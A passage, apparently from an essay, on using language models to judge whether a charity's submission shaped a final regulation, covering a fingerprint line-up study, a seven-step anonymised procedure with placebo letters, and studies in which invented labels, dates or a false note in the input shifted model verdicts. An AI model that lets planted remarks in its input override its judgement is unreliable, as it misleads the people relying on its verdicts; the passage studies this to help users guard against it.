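| Guilty suspects matched | 67.7% | 38.5% |
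| Innocent suspects matched | 35.7% | 13.2% |

The line-up protected innocent suspects but also missed many guilty ones. These rates give a d-prime of about 0.8 for both methods. The comparison is rough because choosing from four prints isn't a yes-or-no task, but Rath and colleagues also found that the methods distinguished guilty from innocent suspects about equally well. The line-up made participants more overconfident, even though it gave them feedback whenever they chose a filler. A second experiment with 105 forensic science students had similar results.

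If models behave like these students, asking them which of several unnamed letters the text used would credit the charity falsely less often, but would also miss some of its real influence. The rivals' letters are also not true fillers, because any of them may have influenced the text. Asking the same question about each letter separately and comparing the lists may work better, though nobody appears to have tested either approach.

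### A procedure for one user

The charity's director doesn't need 200 placebos to get a more trustworthy answer about one submission. The following steps take an afternoon:

1. **Fix the criteria.** Before asking anything, write down what counts as a match, for example "the final text contains a requirement that the submission asked for and the draft lacked". Choose the model, the wording and the number of runs.
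2. **Remove names and hopes.** Call the charity "Organisation A" in every file, including the agency's preamble, so that any official credit remains visible. Use a session without memory of earlier chats.
3. **Add the draft and rival submissions.** Include the draft's preamble. Ask the same question about a few rival letters and one letter to a different consultation.
4. **Ask for evidence on both sides.** For each recommendation, request the best evidence that the final text adopted it and the best evidence against.
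5. **Require exact quotations.** Run an exact text search for each one in the file it supposedly comes from, then in the draft.
6. **Run an alignment program.** Compare the submission with whatever is new in the final text, and read any shared wording that the model missed.
7. **Report every run.** If recommendation 9 counted as a match in two runs out of five, tell the funder that.

The comparison letters in step 3 act as a placebo test. If the model finds 12 matches for the charity's letter and 11 for a letter the ministry never received, the 12 matches are little evidence of influence.

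Nobody has tested the full procedure, and the evidence for the individual steps varies:

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria | Reasonable | Choosing models and prompts afterwards can produce almost any conclusion, but no study has tested this remedy on influence tracing |
| Remove names and hopes | Tested indirectly | Labels and remarks change verdicts in other tasks |
| Add the draft and rivals | Reasonable | The draft exposed the false match at Trona; the nearest test of adding rivals is the fingerprint line-up |
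| Ask for evidence on both sides | Tested on other tasks, with mixed results | Similar instructions helped reasoning models solve number puzzles; a structured comparison of hypotheses did not help Otzipka and Volbert's participants |
| Require exact quotations | Partly tested | A text search catches invented quotations, but asking for evidence does little to stop a model deferring |
| Run an alignment program | Tested for shared wording | It can't detect influence and misses most paraphrases |
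| Report every run | Reasonable | It reveals selective reporting but doesn't make any single run more accurate |

*The Silent Judge* (2025) gives some direct support for removing names. In that study, researchers attached invented labels to pairs of responses and then swapped them. The model judges preferred responses labelled as human-written to ones labelled as having an unknown source. They also preferred responses dated 2025 to ones dated 1950, and on one dataset swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16%. The director needs dates to establish which text came first, but can check them without the model.

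Brown and colleagues tried several fixes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that requiring evidence helped little. Without any fix, the false note reversed 18% of the model's correct verdicts. Making the model list the criteria itself and cite specific evidence for each reduced this only to 16%. A one-line warning that earlier verdicts in the input might be unreliable reduced it to 5%.

The warning also made correct notes less effective. When the model's original verdict was wrong, a note pointing to the right answer corrected it 30% of the time without the warning and 12% of the time with it. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to counter, so it may work less well on other remarks. For the director, deleting the hopeful remark is safer than adding a warning about it. If the preamble says that the ministry changed the deposit cap because of Organisation A's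 letter, a model told to distrust stated conclusions might discount the best evidence in the file.
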